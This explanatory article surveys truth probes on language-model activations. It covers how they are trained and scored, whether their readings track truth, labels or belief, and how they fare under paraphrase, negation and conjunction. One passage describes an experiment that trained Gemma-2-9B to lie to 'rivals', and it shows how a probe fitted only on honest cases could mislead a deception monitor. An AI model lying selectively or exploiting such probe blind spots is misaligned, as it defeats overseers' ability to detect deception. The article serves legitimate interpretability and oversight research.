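# Do truth-probe readings stay stable across paraphrase, negation, language and topic, and is that evidence of belief?

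## What is a truth probe, and how is it trained and scored?

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a language model computes while reading a statement and turns them into a score for whether the statement is true. Researchers build truth probes because a model's answers are weak evidence of what information it has stored. Models sometimes write falsehoods because they lack the right information, and sometimes despite having it. Asking early models directly hardly worked. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It’s Lying*, asked Meta's OPT-6.7b to judge simple statements, about half of them true, and its accuracy never exceeded 52% without worked examples in the prompt. A small network that used the same model's internal numbers as input averaged 71%.

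Many people who use these probes hope the score reflects what the model believes. If it does, the score should stay much the same when someone rewords or translates a statement, flip when they insert "not", and remain reliable on topics absent from the probe's training data. Whether probes pass those tests, and whether passing would show belief, depends a good deal on how people build and score the probes.

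### From a sentence to an activation

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, first splits a sentence such as "The city of Paris is in France." into tokens, here roughly the seven words and the full stop. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates every token's vector using that vector and the vectors of the tokens before it. The vector for the full stop can therefore draw on the whole sentence, but the vector for "The" can't contain any information from "France", which comes later.

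An *activation* is the vector for one token at one layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly uses Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. The Paris sentence has eight tokens, so it produces 256 activations across the 32 layers. A truth probe usually reads only the last token's activation at one chosen layer.

There is some experimental support for reading at the end of the sentence. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that ended with the false claim that Chicago is in Canada and had the model label it TRUE or FALSE. They then ran the same prompt with "Toronto" and copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one at a time, to see which copies pushed the answer towards TRUE. Three clusters mattered. One sat over the city's name and one at the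 very end of the prompt, where the answer forms. The remaining cluster sat over the statement's last word and full stop, where a summary of the whole statement would plausibly be. (The 70-billion-parameter version showed this cluster for sentences about cities but not for sentences about Spanish words, so it is no law of nature.)

The choice of layer also affects a probe's accuracy. Azaria and Mitchell tried five layers in each of two models and got the highest average accuracy from the 20th of 32 layers in OPT-6.7b and the 16th of 32 in LLaMA-2-7b.

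Azaria and Mitchell guessed that language models separate true from false because it helps them predict the next words. After "The sun orbits the Earth", the next words may well describe this as an old misconception; after the true version, they are more likely to be about other planets. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) showed that this can happen in a one-layer transformer. They trained it on data where true statements appear alongside other true statements, and false alongside false. The network first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false, which then lowered its prediction error. This is one way the separation could arise, demonstrated in a toy model, though they also found a matching pattern in full-sized models.

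### Fitting the probe

To fit a probe, a researcher collects statements of known truth value, gives each a label y (1 for true, 0 for false), runs them through the model and saves the activation h for each. A *linear probe* then computes

p = sigmoid(w·h), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid maps that sum to a value between 0 and 1, so a sum of 2 becomes 0.88, 0 becomes 0.5, and −2 becomes 0.12. The output p is the probe's *reading* of the statement. w can be pictured as an arrow in the space of activations. It is called a *truth direction* because the reading depends on how far h lies along that arrow.

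Logistic regression, the usual way to find w, adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty of −log p for each statement labelled true and −log(1 − p) for each one labelled false. For a true statement, a reading of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.11 and a reading of 0.1 gives 2.30. Poulis and colleagues subtract the average activation, fit their city probe this way on 1,116 sentences, and hold out another 478 for testing.

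With 1,116 training points in 4,096 dimensions, some w will generally separate any labelling of the training sentences perfectly, even a random one. A good fit to the training data therefore shows almost nothing, and nearly all the evidence comes from the held-out sentences.

Marks and Tegmark favour a simpler method that needs no fitting. They take the mean activation of the true statements and subtract the mean activation of the false ones: w = μ⁺ − μ⁻. They prefer this *difference-of-means* direction because logistic regression can separate true from false statements well without finding the direction along which the model stores truth. This happens if the model stores an unrelated feature along a direction that is not at right angles to the truth direction. Logistic regression then tilts w away from the unrelated feature to get a cleaner split.

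"The Geometry of Truth" reports an experiment that added each probe's direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish words and measured how far the model's answer moved towards TRUE. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model became as confident as it is for true statements. With directions derived from city sentences in LLaMA-2-13B, logistic regression scored 0.13 and difference of means 0.77, although the two kinds of probe classify the Spanish statements about equally well. Probes with similar accuracy can therefore find directions that differ greatly in their effect on the model's answers. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the gap almost vanished (0.55 against 0.58).

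Contrast-consistent search (CCS) does without labels altogether, by requiring a statement and its negation to get opposite scores.

A *non-linear probe* puts extra layers between the activation and the score. Azaria and Mitchell's has three, of 256, 128 and 64 units. These layers let the probe detect patterns that no single weighted sum can express, such as "exactly one of these two features is present", but they also make its success harder to interpret. A strong enough probe might compute whether a statement is true from separate features (this city, that country) even if the model never combined them, whereas the success of a plain weighted sum suggests that the model had already combined them. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) concludes that simple supervised probes are enough wherever a model represents truth distinctly.

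Azaria and Mitchell checked whether their probe was merely memorising. It fitted 86.4% of its training sentences with the real labels and 62.5% with randomly shuffled labels. They concluded that the probe lacks the capacity to memorise everything. But it has over a million weights and trained for only five passes through the data, so the short training probably partly explains the result. Either way, the real labels correspond to something in the activations that random labels do not.

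### Accuracy and AUROC

*Accuracy* is the share of statements the probe puts on the correct side of a threshold, normally 0.5. *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the probe ranks statements, without using a threshold. Google's teaching page *Classification* defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. The example below uses four statements and three invented probes.

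| Statement | True? | Generous probe | Guessing probe | Upside-down probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | yes | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| The city of Toronto is in Canada. | yes | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| The city of Baghdad is in China. | no | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| The city of Chicago is in Canada. | no | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| **Accuracy at 0.5** | | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| **AUROC** | | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

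Two true and two false statements make four true–false pairs. The generous probe ranks the true statement higher in all four pairs, so its AUROC is 1.0, but it labels every statement true, so its accuracy is only 50%. The guessing probe has the same accuracy but ranks the true statement higher in only two pairs, so its AUROC is 0.5. Only the generous probe is useful, because its scores separate true statements from false ones, and accuracy alone doesn't show this difference.

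Azaria and Mitchell tested their truth probe on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written. The probe classified about 70% of them as true, and the best layer reached 64% accuracy with an AUROC of 0.76. Raising the threshold for classifying a sentence as true from 0.5 to about 0.88 increased accuracy to 71%.

The upside-down probe gets every pair wrong, but it carries as much information as a perfect probe, because replacing each reading p with 1 − p raises its AUROC to 1.0. An AUROC near 0 therefore means that the probe's readings track a feature closely tied to truth, but in reverse. An AUROC of 0.5 indicates no usable ranking.

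In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained Gemma-2-9B on a simple game. The prompt tells the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Once the model lied to rivals every time, Jayabahu fitted a probe for the true bit on ally conversations only and tested it on rival ones. Its AUROC at the last layer was 0.006. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the information was still there, although someone watching for deception might conclude from the first score that the model had hidden or dropped it. Because the prompt states the bit, the second probe may just be reading a retained copy of the input.

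### Truth, label and belief

The problem in that game was the choice of training examples. With allies, the true bit is always the same as the answer the model is supposed to give. A probe trained only on allies could therefore be detecting either one, and testing it on more allies would not show which.

Ordinary truth probes have a version of this problem. If a probe gives the Paris sentence a reading of 0.97, the reading may be high because the sentence is true, because the experimenter labelled sentences like it "true", or because the model takes Paris to be in France. All three hold for this sentence, so we can't tell from the reading which one explains it.

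A statement's label can be wrong, and a mistaken model's belief can differ from both the label and the truth. Azaria and Mitchell acknowledge that "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" is true in winter, but all three human judges in their study marked it as false. They also give the example of a sentence that places Tiztoutine, a Moroccan town, in Niger. If a model has learned that error, a probe that follows the model's belief should read the sentence as true, which would be scored as a mistake because the label is "false". Perfect accuracy on facts that the model has wrong would therefore be evidence against the probe reading belief.

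Training on labels cannot show whether a probe tracks truth, the labels or the model's beliefs, because the penalty depends only on the activation and the label. Researchers such as Marks and Tegmark also deliberately pick statements that the model almost certainly gets right. This is a sensible way to keep ignorance out of the experiment, but it makes truth, label and belief coincide across the whole training set, so the fitted probe would be the same whichever of the three it was meant to detect.

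Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, use an analogy to show how a probe can match the truth without matching what the model believes. Someone forecasts share prices using only the advice of an uncle who is reliably wrong. The forecaster does very well by predicting the opposite of whatever the uncle says. All the information in the forecasts comes from the uncle, but they contradict what he thinks. A probe is in the forecaster's position because it is trained to give accurate scores, however it derives them from the model's activations.

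Implanting false facts in a model helps test whether probe readings follow belief or truth. *Believe It or Not* (2025) did this by prompting and by further training, then applied probes trained on ordinary general knowledge. On these probes, the implanted falsehoods looked more like known truths than known falsehoods. This is expected if readings follow belief, and it counts against the idea that probes simply detect truth.

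By contrast, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures, which it did convincingly. But probe readings for falsehoods those figures would have believed rose by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1. The readings evidently don't just reflect what the model will say. Still, Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" only as shorthand, and they allow that their probes may track something related, such as a statement's coherence or how likely it is to appear in text.

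### Statements and answers

Two kinds of probe have similar names. A *statement-truth probe* scores whether a statement given to the model is true, while an *answer-correctness probe* scores whether the model's own answer to a question is correct. If a user asks "Is Paris in Spain?" and the model replies "No", a statement-truth probe should give "Paris is in Spain" a low score because the statement is false, and an answer-correctness probe should give the reply a high score because it is correct.

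*LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces knowledge from training data to model outputs, trains its probe in much the same way. It pairs each question with one correct and one incorrect answer, taking the incorrect one from the model's own attempts where possible. It then fits a logistic regression to the last token's activation at each layer and keeps the layer with the best AUROC on a separate set of questions.

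*No Answer Needed* (2025) uses a difference-of-means probe on the activation right after the question, before the model has written anything, to predict whether the answer will be correct. Since there is no answer yet for the model to believe or disbelieve, the probe must be detecting something more like how well the model can handle the question. This is useful for catching errors but provides little evidence about any particular belief. The tests of rewording, negation and translation mostly concern statement-truth probes.

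### The two standard collections of test sentences

Much of the evidence comes from two collections, both from 2023 and both built for models that are now long out of date.

Azaria and Mitchell, whose preprint appeared in April 2023, assembled 6,084 sentences on six topics: 1,458 on cities, 1,200 on companies, 1,008 on animals, 930 on chemical elements, 876 on inventions and 612 on general scientific facts. For the first five topics, they built true sentences from reference tables and made false ones by borrowing a value from another row, so hydrogen might get the atomic number 34. For the scientific facts, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and their opposites, had two people check them, and dropped 48 that either person questioned. They trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) re-examined the probe and the sentences.

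Marks and Tegmark published their datasets in October 2023. They wanted simpler and more uniform sentences, so they used a single template for each set. The city sentences cover places with more than 500,000 people. Each country appears as often in false sentences as in true ones, so a sentence ending in "China" is no more likely to be true than any other. Marks, who speaks Spanish, checked the translation sentences by hand and removed ambiguous words. The comparison sentences use numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine, written as words.

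| Collection | Set | Labelled true | Labelled false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell | Cities | Oranjestad is a city in Aruba | Rome is the name of a country |
| | Companies | Meta Platforms has headquarters in United States | Exxon Mobil engages in the provision of banking and financial services |
| | Animals | The llama has a diet of herbivore | The hyena has a freshwater habitat |
| | Elements | The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1 | Indium is in the Lanthanide group |
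| | Inventions | Grace Hopper invented the COBOL programming language | Alan Turing invented the power loom |
| | Scientific facts | Comets are icy celestial objects that orbit the sun | Ice sinks in water due to its higher density |
| Marks and Tegmark | Cities | The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine | The city of Baghdad is in China |
| | Translations | The Spanish word 'imaginar' means 'to imagine' | The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor' |
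| | Comparisons | Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four | Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four |

Marks and Tegmark also made versions with "not", versions that join two city sentences with "and" or "or", and a control set of non-factual text that ends in either a likely or an unlikely word. The control set matters because true sentences also tend to be probable. Across the plain translation sentences, truth and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text correlate at 0.95. In the versions with "not", the correlation is −0.89, so a probe that merely measured probability would tend to score false sentences above true ones.

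Both collections remain in use. In 2026, Poulis and colleagues took their basic city sentences from Marks and Tegmark, and Sturgeon and colleagues trained on 800 true and 800 false statements from the same source. The sentences are convenient because they are simple, but that simplicity also means that nearly every true one is uncontroversial and widely believed. Marks and Tegmark say their data cannot separate truth from these other two properties.

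## Why would stable readings be evidence that a probe tracks belief?

Someone who believes that Paris is in France will also accept "France contains Paris" and "Paris se trouve en France", and reject "Paris is not in France", because the belief is about Paris and France, not a particular English sentence. If a probe tracks that belief, it should classify the first two sentences as true and the third as false. We wouldn't expect this pattern from a probe that responds to a feature of the wording, such as sentence length or a stock phrase, because rewording a sentence usually changes the feature.

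The argument from stability therefore compares two explanations of a probe's success on ordinary test sentences. Both predict high accuracy on those sentences, but their predictions differ when a researcher rewords a sentence without changing its meaning, or reverses its meaning by adding one small word. The argument assumes only that a reading of belief would have to behave in certain ways, not that the model has beliefs.

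### The relations between readings

We treat the probe's readings as degrees of belief, where p is its reading of statement A and q is its reading of statement B. The values of p and q below are invented, and the other readings follow from them.

| Statement | Relation | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | statement A | p = 0.9 |
| France is the country where the city of Paris is. | paraphrase of A | 0.9 |
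| La ville de Paris se trouve en France. | translation of A | 0.9 |
| The city of Paris is not in France. | negation of A | 0.1 |
| The city of Toronto is in Canada. | statement B | q = 0.8 |
| The city of Paris is in France and the city of Toronto is in Canada. | conjunction of A and B | 0.7 to 0.8 |

*Paraphrase and translation* leave p unchanged, because both versions are true in exactly the same circumstances. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of a cup to the right of a dog and a dog to the left of a cup. Finding exact paraphrases takes some care. The paper also pairs "Seven is larger than two" with "Two is smaller than or equal to seven", but the second sentence makes a slightly weaker claim, so its reading could properly be a little higher.

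If a claim A has probability p, its *negation* should have probability 1 − p, because exactly one of the two is true. Levinstein and Herrmann started their tests with negation because formal theories define belief over sets of claims that include the negation of every claim in the set.

The rule needs adjusting if a probe has a third option. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) uses a probe that divides its reading among "true", "false" and "neither". Suppose a statement gets 0.6 for "true", 0.1 for "false" and 0.3 for "neither". If "neither" stays "neither" under negation, the negated statement should get 0.1 for "true", not 0.4.

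The reading for a *conjunction* should fall between max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q). The upper limit holds because a conjunction can't be more probable than either part. For the lower limit, if p is 0.9 and q is 0.8, A has a 0.1 chance of being false and B a 0.2 chance. If they are never false together, there is a 0.3 chance that one of them is false, which leaves 0.7 for the conjunction. Multiplying p by q gives 0.72, but that is right only if the statements are independent. If B were "Paris is in Europe", the conjunction should get the same reading as A, since A already implies B. The test is stricter when p and q are close to 0 or 1. When both are 0.5, any reading from 0 to 0.5 passes.

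Conjunctions can reveal a fault that paraphrase and negation tests miss. An inverted probe, which gives 1 − p wherever a sound probe gives p, will pass every paraphrase and negation test. Suppose the sound probe gives 0.9 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.75 for their conjunction. The inverted probe then gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0.25, so it scores the conjunction above both parts, although a conjunction can't be more probable than either part.

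These relations all follow from the laws of probability, and a classic argument for why degrees of belief should obey those laws uses bets. Suppose someone has a degree of belief of 0.7 in A and 0.5 in its negation, and treats these as fair prices for bets. They will pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if A is true and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if A is false. Exactly one ticket pays, so they spend $1.20 to get $1 back. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes testing language models with a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, which states that a set of probabilities avoids every such guaranteed loss exactly when it can be extended to a single consistent probability assignment. A probe doesn't bet, but the theorem implies that readings which pass every check of this kind could all come from one picture of the world. Running the checks doesn't require knowing which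 statements are true. As Andrews points out, that picture could still be badly wrong.

If a probe tracks belief, its reading of a statement should also fit the text before it. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) gives rules for this. A supporting sentence shouldn't lower the reading, a contradicting one shouldn't raise it, and an unrelated or scrambled one should leave it unchanged. The right rule is less clear when the prompt denies a premise. Suppose a prompt says that the description "Four children are playing in some water" is incorrect, then continues with "The children are wet." The denial should remove the support for the second sentence if the model accepts what the prompt says, but should make no difference if the model relies on its own view of the premise. A probe that responds to the premise can't satisfy both rules, so the right one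 depends on how the model treats what it reads.

### Why a new topic is a different kind of test

The table's reading for Toronto could have been anything. How strongly someone believes that Paris is in France doesn't determine how strongly they should believe that hydrogen has atomic number 1. Readings of 0.9 and 0.2 for those statements don't conflict, and a person who knows geography but no chemistry might well have those beliefs. To find out whether a probe trained on cities works on chemical elements, a researcher has to compare its readings with true/false labels and count the errors. This is a *transfer test*, whereas the checks on paraphrase, negation and conjunction are *consistency tests*.

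Consistency tests can use statements that nobody can label. Herrmann and Levinstein's example is the number of stars in the Milky Way. We don't know whether it is even or odd, but it must be one or the other, so the probe's readings for "the number is even" and "the number is odd" should add up to 1. A model with no information about the answer can still pass, with a reading of 0.5 for each statement.

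However, a probe may fail a transfer test on chemistry because the model never learned much chemistry or because the labels are wrong. The model may also have learned the chemistry but store truth about elements along a different direction from the one the probe measures.

A researcher who runs an English-trained probe on French sentences can report its accuracy, which is a transfer test, or compare its reading of each sentence with its reading of the English original, which is a consistency test. The results can differ a good deal. A probe that is 80% accurate in both languages could still classify the two sentences differently in up to 40% of the pairs, if its errors in French and English fall on different statements.

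### Published standards for a representation of belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose that an internal representation counts as belief-like to the extent that it meets four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They partly build on the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's more general account of when a model represents a property of its input, such as whether a word is a noun. Her three criteria, given in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), are information, use and misrepresentation.

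| Standard | What it means for a truth probe | What stability tests can add |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy; Harding's information | Readings match the truth on subjects the model should know | Transfer tests measure this; consistency tests don't |
| Coherence | Readings of logically related statements fit together | Consistency tests measure this directly |
| Uniformity | One way of decoding works for every subject | Transfer tests measure this |
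| Use, in both accounts | The model relies on the representation to produce its output | Nothing |
| Harding's misrepresentation | The representation can be wrong about a statement | Some indirect support |

*Accuracy* is on the list because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model performs well. Herrmann and Levinstein compare attributing beliefs to a model with interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter starts with obvious matters, such as whether there are chairs in the room, and assumes that the speaker is mostly right about those. Harder topics, such as monetary policy, come later.

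*Coherence* covers the relations above, and also requires that the same method of measurement work on logical combinations of sentences, not just simple ones.

*Uniformity* is a strict standard. Herrmann and Levinstein would count a model as using two decoding schemes if it stored truth along a single line but reversed the direction for some subjects. They also call this standard pragmatic. A model that tracked truth in a different way for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers couldn't find them with one probe. A failed transfer test is therefore weaker evidence against belief than a failed consistency test.

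Stability tests cannot show *use*, because they only compare readings with other readings or with labels. A probe could give perfectly consistent readings of information that the model's later layers don't use. Similarly, in the example of the forecaster with the unreliable uncle, the forecasts may be coherent and accurate, but the uncle buys shares based on his own predictions, so Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the forecasts don't represent the uncle's beliefs.

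Testing whether the model uses the information a probe reads requires an intervention. For example, a researcher could push the activation for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and check whether the model stops recommending an umbrella for a walk in the rain. Marks and Tegmark intervened in this way in their experiment with Spanish words.

The *misrepresentation* criterion is meant to explain errors. In Harding's example, a model wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model treated "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if an activation can represent a noun as a verb. Philosophers disagree about whether misrepresentation should be a separate criterion. Herrmann and Levinstein consider it redundant for truth, since anything that can mark statements as true can also mark false ones as true. *Representation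 in large language models* (2025) has a nearly identical information condition but drops misrepresentation, arguing that it explains nothing by itself.

Stable readings help a little in distinguishing a model's mistakes from noise. Suppose a probe gives a high reading to the false claim that Tiztoutine is in Niger. That reading might be noise, but a settled mistake in the model becomes more likely if the French version also gets a high reading and the negation gets a low one.

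Stability tests can't settle whether a model believes something or only imagines it, because the contents of an imagined scene can be just as coherent as the contents of a belief. In *Are language models rational?* (2024), Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues argue that a false belief is defective just because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that one is a head chef. By that standard, they suggest, a model trained only to predict text may have no beliefs, because its internal states are correct if they help with prediction, whether or not they are true. Further training that rewards truthfulness could change this. Herrmann and Levinstein reject inferring how a system works from its training goal. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet we track the truth, at least in some domains.

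### How much a passed test is worth

Stable readings are evidence that a probe tracks belief to the extent that they are more likely if it tracks belief than if it tracks a surface feature. All the numbers in this part are invented.

Suppose the odds are 1 to 4 that a probe tracks belief and not a surface feature, which is a probability of 0.2. It then takes a rewording test. A belief-tracking probe has a 0.8 chance of passing (less than 1 because probes are noisy and models sometimes misread awkward sentences), and a surface-tracking probe has a 0.1 chance. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of these chances:

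new odds = old odds × 0.8/0.1 = 1/4 × 8 = 2.

The odds are now 2 to 1 in favour of belief, a probability of 0.67. A failure would have multiplied the earlier odds by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, and lowered the probability to 0.05.

The factor of 8 depends heavily on the surface-tracking probe having only a 0.1 chance of passing, and in a badly chosen test that chance is much higher. If the rewording only replaces "is in" with "is located in", a surface-tracking probe might pass seven times in ten, and the factor falls to 1.1. Contrast-consistent search trains probes to give opposite readings for a statement and its negation, so they are almost certain to pass a negation test on similar sentences, whatever feature they track.

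The calculation also compares only two explanations. A probe that tracks what people commonly believe would pass about as often as one that tracks the model's own belief, so passing doesn't show which of the two a probe tracks.

After another rewording test, we can multiply by 8 again, for a total of 64, only if the results are independent under each explanation, so that passing one test doesn't change the chance of passing the other. Similar tests are rarely independent. Imagine a probe that responds to how often "Paris" and "France" appear together in text. If it passes when "is in" becomes "is located in", it will almost certainly pass when "is in" becomes "lies in", because both names are still there.

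| Second test, after a pass on the first | Chance of passing if belief | Chance of passing if surface feature | Factor | Both tests together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent test | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 64 |
| Another rewording of the same kind | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1.06 | 8.4 |
| Negation | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 32 |

From the same starting odds, a factor of 64 would raise the probability of belief to 0.94. Passing the similar rewording leaves it at 0.68, barely higher than after one test. Passing the negation test raises it to 0.89, because a probe that responds only to the two names would give "Paris is not in France" a high reading and fail.

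Other fields have the same problem. *Honey authenticity*, a paper on reporting food test results, describes a cautious approach of counting only one of two strongly correlated findings. For medical tests, *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* accepts the assumption of independence only where the tests rely on different biology.

Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* gives a more useful rule for choosing the next test. Under this rule, a further test strengthens the case if the favoured explanation predicts one result and a surviving rival predicts another, even if the test is like the earlier ones in every other way. For example, in 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He tried pollen from other plants, which ruled out the unusual shape of the original grains as the cause. Testing more kinds of pollen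 would have added less and less, because some vital force in living matter could explain all the results. Brown ruled that out by testing powdered minerals, which also jiggled. If a probe has passed several rewordings, the next test should be one it would probably fail if it were tracking one of the remaining surface features.

### Human beliefs also shift with wording

People break these relations as well. They often judge a conjunction more probable than one of its parts, and psychologists have found this in many experimental set-ups. People also choose differently when someone describes the same options as gains instead of losses (a *framing effect*). We don't conclude from this that people have no beliefs, so it is unclear why a similar failure should count against a probe.

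One reply is that belief doesn't require perfect coherence. Herrmann and Levinstein think human beliefs are coherent enough for theories of belief to be useful, and they hold models to the same standard. Dies and colleagues calculated how far probe readings for pairs of statements and for conditionals of the form "Given x, P" would have to move to become coherent. Exact coherence was uncommon, but the median adjustment was only between 0.015 and 0.062, depending on the subject. However, they trained the probe for conditionals on labels that follow the same logic, so the training may explain some of the coherence.

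Some framing effects may also be reasonable. Levinstein and Herrmann mention economists who argue that people in these experiments draw information from what the experimenter chose to mention. A patient who hears "ninety in a hundred survive" may reasonably infer that the doctor recommends the operation. If a new wording adds a hint like that, it isn't a pure paraphrase, and the probe's reading can change without being inconsistent.

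A stable belief can also lie behind unstable choices. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models 16 questions about each case, with 500 cases in each of three areas. Some questions framed the same decision in different ways. For example, when the decision was whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, a question might say to test if the chance of disease is above 33%, that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or that testing is a bet that wins two points or loses one. Weaker models responded differently to these framings, and often required a higher probability before acting when the decision was a bet. A single inferred degree of belief for each case still accounted for systematic variation across all the framings. In the strongest models, the framing effects largely disappeared.

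This defence works less well for probes. In Smolin and Wilder's account, the distortion arises between the belief and the choice, and a probe is supposed to read the belief before that happens. If its readings change with the framing, either the belief has changed or the probe is measuring something else.

A failed test can also be due to the measurement. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested the negation relation on output probabilities, not probe readings, from the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B. The average violation was 0.293 when the probabilities came from the model's first output token and 0.122 when the model wrote them out in words. The weights and questions were the same, so much of the incoherence depended on how the researchers read the probabilities. Similarly, a failed test is evidence first against the probe, since another probe on the same model might pass.

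Even if the fault lies in the model, a single incoherent pair of readings could mean either that the model is *irrational* or that it is *arational*. Hofweber and colleagues call a person with contradictory beliefs irrational, and a toaster arational because standards of rationality don't apply to it.

The objection is right that failure doesn't prove the absence of belief, but accepting it also makes a pass weaker evidence of belief. Suppose belief-tracking probes are as sensitive to framing as people are, and pass only 50% of the time instead of 80%. A failure then lowers the odds that a probe tracks belief much less, multiplying them by 0.56 instead of 0.22, but a pass multiplies them by only 5 instead of 8.

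Human inconsistency doesn't excuse every inconsistency in a probe's readings. People overestimate the probability of conjunctions and are swayed by how a doctor phrases things, but hardly anyone firmly accepts both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". If a probe gives 0.9 to both, human framing effects don't explain the failure.

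## Do readings reverse when a statement is negated?

The early probes mostly failed this test, and on some sets of sentences they did worse than guessing. Later results are better but vary a good deal with the model, layer and training sentences.

### Probes trained on affirmative sentences

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes on Meta's 60-layer LLaMA 30B. They added a seventh topic, capital cities, and kept the best of ten probes for each topic and layer. On ordinary sentences about a topic left out of the probes' training data, accuracy ranged from 69% for elements to 97% for capitals, which overlap heavily with the cities set.

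They then negated some of the sentences about scientific facts and companies, so "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half the negated sentences were true, so guessing would score about 50%. They trained some probes only on affirmative sentences from the other topics. They trained the rest on all seven affirmative sets, including the affirmative version of every test sentence, plus negated sentences from the topic not being tested.

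| Test topic | Layer | Affirmative sentences | Negated, after affirmative-only training | Negated, after training with some negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 60 (last) | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| | 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| | 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| Companies | 60 (last) | 72.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |
| | 56 | 76.6% | 46.0% | 62.9% |
| | 52 | 74.2% | 43.1% | 59.6% |

A score of 37% is more informative than a score of 50%, because a probe can only score that far below chance by picking up information related to truth and applying it backwards. If "not" just made the readings random, right and wrong answers would roughly balance. A badly placed threshold wouldn't explain the score either, since a probe that labels every negated sentence false is still right about half the time.

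We can estimate how often "not" flipped a reading. Accuracy on the affirmative facts was 82.1%. If "not" flipped every reading, accuracy on their negations would also be 82.1%. If it had no effect, every correct answer would become a wrong one, and accuracy would fall to 17.9%. Actual accuracy was 37.3%, which is what we'd expect if "not" flipped about 30% of the readings. The evidence from the company sentences is weaker. Levinstein and Herrmann had 550 negated ones, so chance would typically move the score by about two percentage points, and 46.0% is not far enough below 50% to show much.

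Adding negated sentences to the training data raised every score, but the best was still only 62.9%. Memorisation can't be the main problem, because probes that weren't trained on the affirmative versions of the test sentences scored even lower. The probes trained with negated sentences were also trained on those affirmative versions, which have the opposite labels, so one that had memorised "earth, sun, true" would get the negation wrong.

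Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that coincides with truth in the training sentences but not in slightly different ones. One feature they suggested is "true and contains no negation". This doesn't fit the results for scientific facts, because a probe tracking that feature would label every negated sentence false and score about 50%. A feature that barely changes when "not" is added fits better, such as how closely the sentence's subject is associated with the rest of it.

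### Building negation into the training

Another approach, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a probe to give opposite readings for a statement and its negation. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They reasoned that few features of a model's activations other than truth would reverse in this way, so a probe that searches for such a feature might find truth without labels.

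CCS starts from *contrast pairs*. These can be a question answered "Yes" and the same question answered "No", or a sentence and its negation. The researcher runs both halves through the model, and the probe gives a reading p⁺ for the affirmative half and p⁻ for the negated half. Training then minimises the sum of two penalties, averaged over all pairs:

consistency loss = (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

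The consistency loss is zero when the two readings add up to 1. A probe trained on this loss alone could give every statement 0.5, so the confidence loss pushes the lower reading towards 0. The table shows both losses for some invented readings.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
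| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Because of the confidence loss, the probe gets a lower loss by answering 0.99 for a statement and 0.01 for its negation than by answering 0.6 and 0.4, even if the model is only 60% sure of the statement. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that CCS readings can therefore show at best which statements a model accepts, not how confident it is.

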